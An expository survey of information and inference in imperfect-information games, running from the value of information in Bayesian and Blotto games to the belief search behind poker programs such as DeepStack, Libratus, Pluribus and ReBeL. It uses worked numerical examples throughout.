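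In *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) consider zero-sum games in which only one player receives information. They prove that the only general restriction on its value is that finer information never lowers the informed player's payoff. Any pattern of payoffs that meets this condition occurs in some zero-sum game. So there is no law of diminishing returns, and a second fact can be worth far more than the first.

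Giving information to both players can hurt one of them. In one of Lehrer and Rosenberg's games, Alice and Bob each choose left or right, and Alice wins a chip if both choose left. With probability one-half, an extra rule applies, and she also wins a chip if both choose right. If neither player knows whether the extra rule applies, Alice wins 1/3 of a chip on average. If only she knows, she chooses right when it applies and left when it doesn't, and she wins 1/2 on average whatever Bob does. If both know, she wins only 1/4 on average, because Bob chooses right when the extra rule doesn't apply. In Kuhn poker, showing both cards hurts Bob, whose average win falls from 1/18 to 0.

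Information can also hurt a player in a zero-sum game if the players start with different beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob can bet one chip on a coin flip, with Alice taking heads and Bob taking tails, and either may decline. Alice believes heads has an 80 percent chance, and Bob believes tails does. Both accept, because each expects to win 0.6 chips. If Bob sees the coin first and Alice knows it, she declines, because he would bet only when he had won. His expected gain falls to 0, since it depended on Alice accepting what he considered a bad bet. The payoffs always sum to zero, but the players' original expectations sum to 1.2. If both believed the coin was fair, each would expect 0 whether or not Bob saw it.

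Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some way of giving a player more information lowers that player's payoff. This seems to contradict what came before, but they measure information in bits and allow any small change to the signal a player receives. Such a change can make the signal more informative about things that don't matter and less informative about things that do, as with Red's two questions about the unknown piece. An extra observation doesn't have this problem, because the player keeps the old one.

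### Exchanging strength for information

Players often have to give up something else that could help them win in order to gain information. DeepNash, the Stratego program, appeared to give something up to hide information when it passed up a sure capture to keep its 9 hidden, but its choice doesn't show exactly how much the secrecy was worth. The value of information can be calculated exactly in simpler games. In *Colonel Blotto*, which Borel introduced in 1921, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a field wins it. In *General Lotto*, a variant that is easier to solve, a player's forces have to match the budget only on average, so a player may send far more than the budget one time and nothing the next.

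Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, study a weaker player who knows how much each field is worth, against a stronger player who knows only the probabilities. In their two-field game, each field is equally likely to be the more valuable one. A player's score is the share of the value they win minus the share they lose. If the weaker player has 60 percent of the stronger one's forces and one field is worth four times as much as the other, the weaker player averages −0.5 without the information and −0.2 with it. In this game, information helps a weaker player who has more than half of the stronger one's forces, but never enough to win on average. With less than half, it doesn't help, because the stronger player can take both fields whatever the weaker one does.

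Information can let a weaker player win on average. Paarporn and colleagues solve a General Lotto game with three fields, one of which is worth more than the others and is equally likely to be any of the three. If the other two are almost worthless, a player with two-thirds of the opponent's forces averages −1/3 without knowing which field is valuable and about +1/2 when they know.

They also calculate the largest part of the budget a player could give up for the information without ending up worse off. For two players of equal strength, the limit depends on what the lesser fields are worth compared with the main one:

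| Value of each lesser field | Largest share of the budget worth paying |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 67 percent |
| A quarter of the main field | 42 percent |
| Half of the main field | 20 percent |

The first figure arises because the uninformed player has to spread forces evenly over three fields. A player who knows which one matters can match those forces there with a third of the budget. Knowing which field is best helps less as the other two become more valuable, and it is worth nothing if all three are worth the same.

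Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, consider information about the opponent's move instead. Red sends forces to a single field, and with probability u a scout tells Blue exactly how many. Blue then either matches the number, which is enough to win, or sends nothing. If B and R are the two budgets, Blue's chance of winning is

- B/R, if B/R is at most u;
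- (u + B/R) / 2, if B/R is between u and 1;
- 1 − (1 − u)² / (2(B/R − u)), if B/R is at least 1.

In the middle case, Blue matches Red whenever the scout succeeds, because matching Red takes R forces on average and always wins, while committing R on average without a scout's report wins only half the time. This uses uR of the budget, and Blue commits the rest when the scout fails. The chance of winning is therefore u plus half of B/R − u, the remaining budget as a fraction of R. In this range, adding ten percentage points to the scouting probability helps exactly as much as adding forces equal to a tenth of R.

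Suppose Blue has 60 percent of Red's forces. Without scouts, Blue wins 30 percent of the time. A scouting probability of 0.2 raises this to 40 percent, and a probability of 0.6 raises it to 60 percent. Scouting beyond that doesn't help, because Blue no longer has enough forces to match Red every time the scout succeeds. At that point Red also switches from sending a random number between 0 and 2R to sending exactly R every time, so scouting reveals nothing new.

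When Blue is stronger, scouting is worth more than extra forces. If Blue has one and a half times Red's forces and a scouting probability of 0.5, a small increase in that probability helps Blue three times as much as an equal increase in its forces, measured as a fraction of Red's. Red's best reply is to gamble by fighting less often but with a larger force when it does.

Brethouwer and colleagues then let Blue divide a budget between forces and scouting. One unit of money buys forces equal to Red's, and scouting that is certain to succeed costs c units. While Blue is weaker than Red, a unit spent on buying equal amounts of forces and scouting adds 1/(1 + c) to the chance of winning, and a unit spent on forces alone adds 1/2. If c is less than 1, Blue should buy both from the start. If c is more than 1, Blue should buy only forces until the budget is fairly large, then add scouting and even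 cut back on forces as the budget grows. A budget of 1 + c guarantees victory, since Blue can then see and match everything Red does.

A less precise report can also help. *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) analyzes a game in which one player has a sensor that shows only whether the opponent has sent more than a threshold amount. With a budget of 10 against 7, that player wins 65 percent of the time without the sensor and 73 percent with the threshold at 13. The sensor never hurts the player who has it, even though the opponent knows the threshold, but it is useless if the threshold is 0 or very high.

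Both sets of results on observing the opponent's forces come from a single contest in which only one side can look. Brethouwer and colleagues also study several fields, but can usually give only upper and lower limits on Blue's chances in that case. They also point out that their fixed price for scouting is unrealistic, because the last details about an enemy usually take far more resources to find than the first.

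## Inferring hidden cards and pieces from what opponents do

A player who acts on a secret gives some of it away. If Bob bets more often with strong hands than with weak ones, each bet is evidence of strength. *Bayes' rule* turns such evidence into a belief. Alice starts with a *prior*, which is the probability of each hidden state before Bob acts. She multiplies it by the probability that Bob would take the observed action in that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, her belief after the action:

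posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(action | h) / Σ prior(h′) × P(action | h′)

where the sum runs over every possible hidden state h′.

### One bet in poker

Suppose all five shared cards are on the table in hold'em, and Bob is equally likely to hold any of 60 hands. Twelve are strong, 18 are medium and 30 are missed draws, which needed one more card to complete a straight or a flush and didn't get it. Bob bets the size of the pot. Alice believes he bets every strong hand, 20 percent of medium hands and 25 percent of missed draws.

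| Bob's hand | Hands | Prior | Chance that he bets | Hands that bet | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12 | 20% | 100% | 12 | 52% |
| Medium | 18 | 30% | 20% | 3.6 | 16% |
| Missed draw | 30 | 50% | 25% | 7.5 | 32% |

If Bob had checked, Alice could have ruled out the strong hands, leaving a 39 percent chance that he held a medium hand and a 61 percent chance that he had missed a draw. If more betting remained, she would use her posterior as the prior for interpreting his next action.

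Alice's hand beats only the missed draws. By calling, she risks one pot to win two (the pot and Bob's bet), so she needs to win at least a third of the time. Her chance is 32.5 percent, so she should fold, though calling would lose only 0.03 pots on average.

The decision depends on the 25 percent, which is Alice's guess about how Bob plays.

| Assumed chance that Bob bets a missed draw | Strong / medium / missed draw after the bet | Average result of calling, in pots |
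|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% / 23% / 0% | −1 |
| 25% | 52% / 16% / 32% | −0.03 |
| 100% | 26% / 8% / 66% | +0.97 |

Alice breaks even by calling if Bob bets 26 percent of his missed draws. He then bets one missed draw for every two hands that beat hers, which is the equilibrium ratio for a pot-sized bet. If Alice assumes that Bob always bets his missed draws but he never does, she expects to win nearly a pot by calling and instead loses a whole one. Her arithmetic is correct, but her inference about Bob's hand can be no more accurate than her assumption about his strategy.

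The prior is more reliable because it comes from counting cards. There are six ways to hold a pair of aces and 16 ways to hold an ace and a king. If Alice has an ace, her opponent can hold a pair of aces in only three ways and an ace and a king in 12.

### Where the assumed strategy comes from

A program can assume that its opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, computed in advance or approximated through self-play. This is fairly safe in two-player zero-sum games, because a program that plays its own part of the equilibrium keeps its guaranteed minimum average result even if its belief about the hidden cards or pieces is wrong.

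Alice can also learn Bob's strategy from earlier hands. If she saw all his cards, she could count how often he did each thing in each situation. In poker, Bob doesn't show the cards he folds, so she often has only totals. For example, when Alice bets with a King in Kuhn poker, Bob is equally likely to have a Jack or a Queen, and if he folds, she doesn't see which. If she assumes he always folds the Jack, she can still work out how often he calls with the Queen. If he folds to her King five times in six, he must be calling with a third of his Queens.

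Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows that a leading Bayesian method can settle on the wrong answer even against an opponent who never changes. The method picks a few complete strategies at random before the match, updates the probability of each as play goes on, and treats their weighted average as the opponent's strategy. If the real strategy lies outside anything the candidates can average to, the method can never reach it. It can fail even when they average to exactly the right answer. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and the three candidates are:

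- 20 percent rock, 40 percent paper, 40 percent scissors;
- 60 percent rock, 30 percent paper, 10 percent scissors;
- 20 percent rock, 30 percent paper, 50 percent scissors.

An equal mixture of the three candidate strategies matches the opponent perfectly. But over a long match, Bayes' rule pushes the probability of the single best-fitting candidate, the 20/40/40 strategy, toward 1. A player who trusted this model would always play scissors, expecting to win 0.2 per game, but would break even. Ganzfried's replacement searches all possible strategies for the one that best explains the whole record. When the opponent's cards stay hidden, it adds up the probabilities of every hand that fits what the player saw. Its estimate approaches the opponent's true strategy if the observations are informative enough.

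### Listing the possibilities

Alice updated her belief by listing all 60 of Bob's possible hands. A program can do the same with the 1,225 hands an opponent may hold in hold'em, and the next section explains how poker programs do it for both players at once. The resulting belief is exact for the assumed strategy, but in other games the list soon becomes too long.

In *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023) count the histories that fit a game's public events, before taking anyone's private cards into account. They prove that listing these histories is efficient only if their number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the game. Oh Hell, a game in which players predict how many tricks they will win, can have more than 10⁶¹ such histories with a 52-card deck.

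In the worst case, finding even one history that fits a player's observations is hard. Solinas and colleagues construct a game in which one player secretly sets each switch in a row to on or off. Each turn reveals a random clue that the setting satisfies, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Finding a setting that satisfies all the clues is a standard problem in computer science that has no efficient solution unless P = NP.

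### Keeping only the constraints

A program can store which identities each piece could have and how many of each identity exist, without listing every possible arrangement. Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, build beliefs this way for games in which everyone sees where the pieces are but not what they are. When a Stratego piece moves, the program rules out Bomb and Flag for that piece. It then checks the counts, which can reveal what other pieces are. If 33 of Blue's 40 pieces have moved, the other seven must be the six Bombs and the Flag.

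This takes little memory, but it shows only what is possible, not how likely it is. Morenville and Piette add probabilities through *belief propagation*. Each piece passes its current probabilities to the count rules that affect it, and each rule passes back how well every identity fits with the other pieces. After several rounds, the probabilities usually settle into an estimate of how often each piece has each identity across the arrangements that remain possible.

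Both versions were tested in a five-piece form of Stratego and in Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards per player. In 1,000 games between otherwise identical programs, the version with probabilities won between 50.1 and 50.9 percent of the time, which is no clear advantage. Neither version uses the opponent's strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether inference from behaviour would have helped. In the poker example, Bob could legally bet with any hand, so a constraint-based belief would stay at 20, 30 and 50 percent after his bet.

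### Keeping a sample

Another way to save memory is to store a random sample of complete hidden states, known as *particles*. Suppose Alice starts with 1,000 of Bob's possible hands, drawn in proportion to the prior: 200 strong, 300 medium and 500 missed draws. After he bets, she keeps each hand with the probability that he would have bet it. On average, she is left with 200 strong hands, 60 medium hands and 125 missed draws, or 52, 16 and 32 percent of the total. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes how the states that survive one move become the starting sample for the next.

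Samples run out when the opponent acts unexpectedly. Alice lost more than 60 percent of hers in one step, and seven such steps would leave about one of the original 1,000. She can copy the remaining samples, but copying can't restore a possibility that none of them contains.

For trick-taking games, Solinas and colleagues sample possible deals whenever the program needs them. Their method finds one deal that fits the cards played so far and the suits that players have shown they don't have. It then repeatedly proposes exchanging a few cards between hands. If the new deal is more likely under the assumed strategies, the method usually accepts it, and otherwise it accepts it only some of the time. In the long run, each deal's share of the samples matches its probability under the correct belief.

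Solinas and colleagues tested Oh Hell positions with 544,320 possible histories and got a good estimate of a position's value from 400 samples, with 20 exchanges before each. This took 8,000 small steps and avoided building and weighing every history. They have not proved how many exchanges larger games would need, and did not test whether better estimates lead to better play.

### Training a network to guess

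During self-play, a computer knows the true hidden state, so it can train a neural network to predict that state from what one player sees. This is a *belief network*. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained one to guess a Hanabi player's own hand. With 25 kinds of card and five cards in a hand, there are up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possibilities. Instead of scoring them all, the network predicts one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

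P(hand | history) = P(c₁ | history) × P(c₂ | c₁, history) × … × P(c₅ | c₁ … c₄, history)

Each step needs only 25 probabilities. Because every prediction takes the earlier ones into account, the network can learn that if the first card is the red 5, the second can't be.

The program starts with a trained strategy, called the blueprint. On its turn, it samples possible hands from the network and throws out any that contradict what it knows. It then tries each legal action on these samples, simulates a few more turns with both players following the blueprint, and estimates the final score. It departs from the blueprint only if another action's estimated score is at least 0.05 points higher.

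Hu and colleagues compared this with SPARTA, an earlier method that lists every possible hand and checks which ones fit the partner's actions. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with the time per game in brackets.

| Cards per hand | Blueprint alone | Exact search (SPARTA) | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (standard) | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
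| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7, with only four information tokens | 23.67 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

In the standard game, Learned Belief Search achieved 91 percent of the benefit of exact search with 4.6 times less computing when it looked 16 turns ahead, and 55 percent with 35.8 times less when it looked one turn ahead. These results are averages over three blueprints of different strength.

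The network's guesses fall furthest short of the exact belief late in the game. They are also unreliable in situations that rarely came up in training. This may be why looking 16 turns ahead worked better than playing on to the end, which is more likely to lead to unfamiliar positions.

The network also assumes that the partner follows the blueprint. When both players searched, each departed from the strategy that the other's network had learned, and the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. Alice had the same problem with Bob's missed draws. Since 2021, Sokota and colleagues have built a Hanabi program whose scores rise with each additional player who searches. Their Stratego program also uses a belief network, and its rating is lower if it ignores the opponent's behaviour when guessing the pieces.

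### Solving a guess as if it were open

A program with a belief about the hidden state still has to choose a move. A popular shortcut is *determinization*. The program samples a hidden state, assumes that all players can see it, and works out how good each move would be. It repeats this for many samples and plays the move with the best average. This is fast because games without hidden state are much easier to solve. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) describes its effect on computer bridge. Bridge programs were hopelessly weak before 1994, by one programmer's account, but by 2001 the program GIB, which relied on determinization, was roughly level with human experts.

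Determinization makes a basic error, which researchers call *strategy fusion*. It solves each possible state separately, with a different plan for each, but a player must act the same way in all the states they can't tell apart. In an example based on rock-paper-scissors from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024), the first player can either leave and lose 0.6 or choose a move, and the second player replies without seeing it. Playing at random averages 0, so the first player should never leave. But in each sampled state, the second player sees the move and beats it, so every move appears to lose 1 and determinization recommends leaving.

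Determinization can also make a program plan as if it will have knowledge it won't have. Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. A player can name the colour now, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. They can also give up 0.1 points to look at the card before naming it, or wait a turn for free and name it then. Looking first is best, with an average of 0.9 points, and the other two choices average 0. But determinization values waiting at 1, because in each sample the colour is already known by the next turn, so the program waits. If the player can delay the decision for free, a program using determinization will never find it worthwhile to give up points for information.

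Hiding information doesn't look worthwhile either. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and make claims about them that an opponent can challenge. *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2023) considers a version with one two-sided die each, where the first player rolls a 1 and could falsely claim a 2. In every state the program samples, the opponent sees the die and challenges the lie. So the program never lies, and an opponent who notices this can infer its die from its claims. With two dice each, an opponent who knew the program's strategy was up to ten times more likely to guess the true state than by chance.

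One remedy is to sample the program's own dice too, from the viewpoint of an onlooker who can't see them. The program then sometimes plans for dice it doesn't have, so its claims reveal less. With three dice each and the program in the first seat, the best possible opponent won 0.313 per game against the ordinary version. That fell to 0.235 when the program took 40 percent of its samples from the onlooker's view, but rose to 0.458 when it took all of them from that view and so ignored its own dice. In the second seat, where play reveals less, mixing the two kinds of sample made the two-dice program easier to beat.

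### Why the shortcut works in skat but not in poker

To find out why such a flawed method plays some games well, Long and colleagues generated thousands of small artificial games and compared determinization with equilibrium play. Determinization did worst when a player's last choice often decided the result. A program that assumes it will get the last choice right does not prepare for it, which is the same mistake as waiting instead of looking at the card. Determinization's advantage over random play grew as players learned the hidden state more quickly, but it lost the most to equilibrium play when they learned it at a moderate pace. If players learn very little, luck decides much of the result, and if they learn very quickly, almost nothing stays hidden for long.

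In skat, a German game for three players, and in hearts, the last choice makes no difference at least 80 percent of the time, and each trick reveals more cards. From results on artificial games, Long and colleagues estimated that determinization would lose only about 0.1 points per game to equilibrium play in skat, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. They also checked real skat positions with three tricks left, where errors lost about 11 tournament points over 180 deals. Luck typically changes a player's total by hundreds of points.

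In Kuhn poker, the last choice affects the payoff half the time, and neither player sees the other's card before the end. If Bob uses determinization, he never bluffs with the Jack, because in every sampled deal Alice can see his card and calls. He always calls a bet with the Queen, because he samples a Jack and a King equally often, even though Alice bets Kings more often than Jacks. Against an equilibrium player, he still wins the usual 1/18 of a chip per hand. But if Alice bets only her Kings and folds her Queens to his bets, he loses 1/6 of a chip per hand. Updating his belief with Bayes' rule would correct the calling mistake but not the failure to bluff.

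A program can reduce strategy fusion by treating the state as hidden for the next few moves and as open only after that. Arjonilla and colleagues tested this in a small version of fog-of-war chess, giving the program 100 seconds per move against an ordinary determinization opponent with one second. The program won 45 percent of games when it treated the state as hidden for only its own next move, as ordinary determinization does, 65 percent with two moves, and 80 percent with three. They found no such gain in Battleship or a simple trick-taking game, where both players see most of what happens.

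Learned Belief Search also samples hidden states, but it avoids the error by playing them out with strategies that use only what each player could see. A card hidden from its owner stays hidden in these simulations, so a hint that identifies it can raise the estimated score.

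## How poker programs search over beliefs

Poker programs keep the cards hidden during search, unlike determinization, which treats them as open. This lets the programs bluff and account for what an opponent won't know. Searching this way is much harder, because the best strategy can depend on options that a player passed up earlier.

### A guess that depends on a sale

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin game. Alice flips a coin and only she sees the result. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can play, and then Bob guesses how it landed. She pays him $1 if he is right, and he pays her $1 if he is wrong.

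If Bob always guesses heads, Alice sells every heads and plays every tails, for an average of $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the opposite and averages $0.25. If he guesses heads with probability h, playing earns her 1 − 2h dollars when the coin is heads and 2h − 1 dollars when it is tails. At h = 1/4, these are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as she would get by selling, so she averages $0 whatever she does. Any other h lets her win an average of |h − 1/4| dollars.

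If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads costs $0.50, Bob should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though his own part of the game is the same. He still has the same two guesses for the same stakes, and Alice has already decided not to sell by the time he guesses.

Bob couldn't work out his strategy from the correct belief about the coin either. In equilibrium, Alice plays equally often with heads and tails, even if the prices are swapped, so Bob should think the two equally likely. Either guess then averages 0. He still has to guess heads with the right frequency, because any other would give Alice a reason to change which coins she sells.

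### Learning from regret

Strong poker programs work out how often to take each action using *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides and repeats the following steps.

1. Start with a strategy that makes every action equally likely at every information set.
2. At each information set, work out the *counterfactual value* of each action. This is the sum of its payoffs over the possible histories, each weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring that history about. The player's own earlier choices don't affect the weights, as if the player had been trying to get there.
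3. Subtract the average value of the current strategy from the value of each action. The difference is the *regret* for not having played that action. Add it to a running total.
4. In the next round, play each action in proportion to its total regret. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, all actions are equally likely again.

In symbols, if vᵗ(a) is the counterfactual value of action a in round t and πᵗ(a) is the probability of playing it,

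rᵗ(a) = vᵗ(a) − Σ πᵗ(b) vᵗ(b)

Rᵗ(a) = r¹(a) + … + rᵗ(a)

πᵗ⁺¹(a) = max(Rᵗ(a), 0) / Σ max(Rᵗ(b), 0)

where the sums run over every available action b.

Suppose Bob holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and Alice bets. In the current round, Alice bets 10 percent of her Jacks and 90 percent of her Kings, and Bob calls half the time. Each of the six possible deals has a probability of 1/6, so the history in which Alice bets a Jack has a weight of 1/60, and the one in which she bets a King has a weight of 9/60. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for a weighted total of −16/60. Folding loses 1 chip either way, for a weighted total of −10/60. Bob's current strategy averages −13/60. Suppose his two running totals stood at 0.10 each.

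| | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value | −16/60 | −10/60 |
| Regret in this round | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| New total | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability in the next round | 25% | 75% |

Alice was bluffing too rarely, so Bob now calls less. But once he calls with a Queen less than a third of the time, Alice does better by bluffing with a Jack than by checking it. In the next round her regret for not bluffing grows, and she starts to bluff more.

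The strategies can keep swinging like this from round to round, but their average, weighted by how often each one would have reached the decision, approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. After T rounds, the upper bound on the average strategy's exploitability is proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

A faster version called CFR+ never lets a running total fall below zero. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used it to almost exactly solve two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹, too many for a program to visit even once.

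For years, programmers solved a smaller version of poker, called an *abstraction*, that allowed only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. The program used the solution as its blueprint for the real game and rounded any unexpected bet to the nearest size in the blueprint.

Poker researchers score such programs in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start the hand. All margins from here on use this unit. A professional aims to win at least 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a blueprint program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 in 2015. It also reports tests of four other blueprint programs against a simple attacker that knew each program's probabilities and picked the best immediate reply, assuming nobody would bet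 again. The attacker won more than 3,000 from each program.

### The public belief state

A program could do better by working out a finer strategy for the hand in progress. The coin game shows that the public cards and the bets so far aren't enough for this, so poker programs start from a *public belief state*, which combines these with a probability, for each player, of every private hand that player could hold. These probabilities are the player's *range*. An onlooker who knew both strategies but saw no private cards could work out both ranges with Bayes' rule.

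*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary referee to explain why searching over beliefs helps. Suppose two players each get one card from a 52-card deck and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, only the referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, 156 probabilities in total. The referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone then updates their beliefs about both cards.

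The two versions are strategically identical, provided the players know each other's strategies. But the state of the second version is the public record plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and everyone can see all of it. As in chess, each state has a single value when both sides play perfectly from there on.

That value is undefined without the ranges. In Kuhn poker, Bob can't work out what his Queen is worth just from knowing that Alice has bet. If she bets only Kings, it is worth −1, because he should fold. If she bets Jacks as often as Kings, it is worth 0, because calling wins as often as it loses. The difference comes entirely from her strategy, since each player's card is hidden from the other in both cases.

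A chess program searches a few moves deep and gives each final position one score. In a game with hidden information, one score per position isn't enough. If a program scored each of the first player's moves in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent in equilibrium, all three would score 0. Always playing rock would then look as good as any other strategy, though a real opponent would switch to paper. A poker program therefore needs scores that depend on the ranges, with a separate value for each private hand. CFR changes the strategies in every iteration, which changes the ranges, so the program must recompute the scores each time.

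### Safe and unsafe search

During a real match, a program can compute its own range from its strategy, but it can't compute the opponent's range because it doesn't have the opponent's strategy. The obvious solution is to assume that the opponent has followed the program's blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* solving.

Suppose Bob's blueprint for the coin game has Alice playing three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. When she plays, Bob computes a 60 percent chance of heads, so he always guesses heads. Alice can then sell every heads and play every tails, and win $0.75 on average. The blueprint had Bob guessing heads half the time, guessing tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeiting $1. That was a poor strategy, but it limited his average loss to $0.50, so his extra calculation increased the average amount he could lose.

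A *safe* method limits what the opponent can earn with each possible secret. The program works out what Alice could earn by playing against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. It then solves a modified game in which Alice may take that amount instead of letting Bob guess. The new strategy must leave her no better off than the blueprint did in either case, whatever she did earlier. Bob meets this requirement if he guesses heads between half and three-quarters of the time. To improve on both limits as much as possible, he guesses heads 5/8 of the time. This is safer than the blueprint, but Alice can still win $0.375.

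Brown and Sandholm's improvement also counts what Alice gave up to get there. When the coin lands heads, she could have sold it for $0.50, so Bob can let her earn up to $0.50 by playing without giving her a reason to do it. This allows the correct frequency of 1/4. (The paper prints 3/4 here, but only 1/4 fits its earlier calculation.) In poker, the same idea stops a program from weakening its strategy to defend against terrible hands that an opponent should have folded at the start.

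*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) compares the methods in three simplified versions of hold'em that are small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

| Method | Smaller two-round game | Larger two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

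Unsafe solving did best in one of the three games and was almost ten times worse than the blueprint in another. Safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in all three. But a player usually can't tell in advance which kind of game they are in, because nobody can calculate exploitability in full no-limit hold'em.

### From DeepStack to Student of Games

**DeepStack** was the first program to search this way through a whole hand of no-limit hold'em. It has no blueprint. Before each action, it solves the next part of the hand afresh. Between actions, it keeps only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with it.

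When DeepStack acts, it updates its own range with Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with the ones it has just computed. It updates both lists again when a new public card appears, but changes neither when the opponent acts. DeepStack keeps no running estimate of the opponent's cards, unlike Alice in the previous section, who worked out Bob's probable cards from his bet. Its next strategy has to stay within the limit for every hand, so the program is protected even against bets it would never have predicted.

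DeepStack looks ahead to the end of the current betting round at most. A neural network then estimates the value of each hand, given the pot, the public cards and both ranges. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on millions of random poker situations that they had solved. Because the program considered only a few bet sizes, each search covered about 10⁷ decision points and took less than five seconds on one graphics card. The simple attacker that had taken more than 3,000 from the blueprint programs lost more than 350 to DeepStack. The attacker could only find simple weaknesses, so DeepStack may still have more complex ones.

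Libratus combined safe search with a blueprint that was detailed in the first two betting rounds and rough in the last two. From the third round onwards, it solved the rest of the hand in real time. It also computed a fresh reply to any bet size the blueprint didn't contain. In a small test game, exploitability was 1,465 when such bets were rounded to a familiar size and 119 when the replies were solved afresh. Against the best earlier program, the Libratus blueprint alone lost by 8 (margin of error 15), while the full version won by 63 (margin of error 28).

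Libratus also repaired weaknesses in its strategy during its match against professionals. Each night, it checked which first-round bet sizes they had used most and how far these were from the sizes in its blueprint. By morning, it had computed and added replies to some of them. Libratus could thus use the professionals' search for weak spots to decide what to fix. Because this method didn't try to exploit their mistakes, it created no new weaknesses.

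**Pluribus** moved to six-player poker, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a spot from a different even spacing, the result is usually uneven. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that beat strong humans in practice.

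Scoring every range for six players would have taken too much computation, so Pluribus avoids it. When its search reaches its limit, it lets each player choose one of four ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or the blueprint shifted towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus's plan is lopsided, one of these choices will beat it, as paper beats a player who always picks rock. Pluribus also works out how it would act with every hand it could hold before acting with its real one, so that its bets don't give the hand away. Its blueprint took 12,400 processor-core hours to compute and cost about $144 at the time. According to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), Libratus had needed more than 15 million core hours.

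**ReBeL**, the program that Brown and colleagues built around the referee idea, learns to value public belief states through self-play. They compare DeepStack's training on random situations to learning Go from boards with stones scattered at random. When they trained a network on random beliefs in a simplified hold'em game, it learned nothing useful, while a network trained through self-play came close to equilibrium. (DeepStack had got round the problem with expert knowledge about which situations to generate.)

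ReBeL also has a simpler way to stay safe. It runs the same search in play as in training, stops at a random round of CFR and assumes that all players use their strategies from that round. The strategy from any single round may be far from equilibrium, but the average over the random choices is close to it. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors program could settle on always rock, always paper or always scissors, each a third of the time, and an opponent who couldn't predict which would have nothing to exploit.

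**Student of Games** (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) used one algorithm for games with and without hidden state. It ran CFR on a search tree, adding new positions wherever they seemed most relevant. It learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose position they see only on certain turns. In Scotland Yard it beat the best earlier program in 55 percent of games, although that program simulated far more positions. It was much weaker than specialist programs in games without hidden state, and won only 2 of 400 games of Go against a strong version of AlphaZero.

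### Matches against professionals

The first four of these programs played humans, with the results below.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals from 17 countries, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 (486 after adjusting for luck) |
| Libratus, January 2017 | Four specialists in the two-player game, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
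| Pluribus, published 2019 | Five professionals at once, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 (standard error 25) |
| Five copies of Pluribus, published 2019 | One professional at a time, two in all | 10,000 | 32 (standard error 15) |
| ReBeL, published 2020 | Dong Kim, a specialist in the two-player game | 7,500 | 165 (standard deviation 69) |

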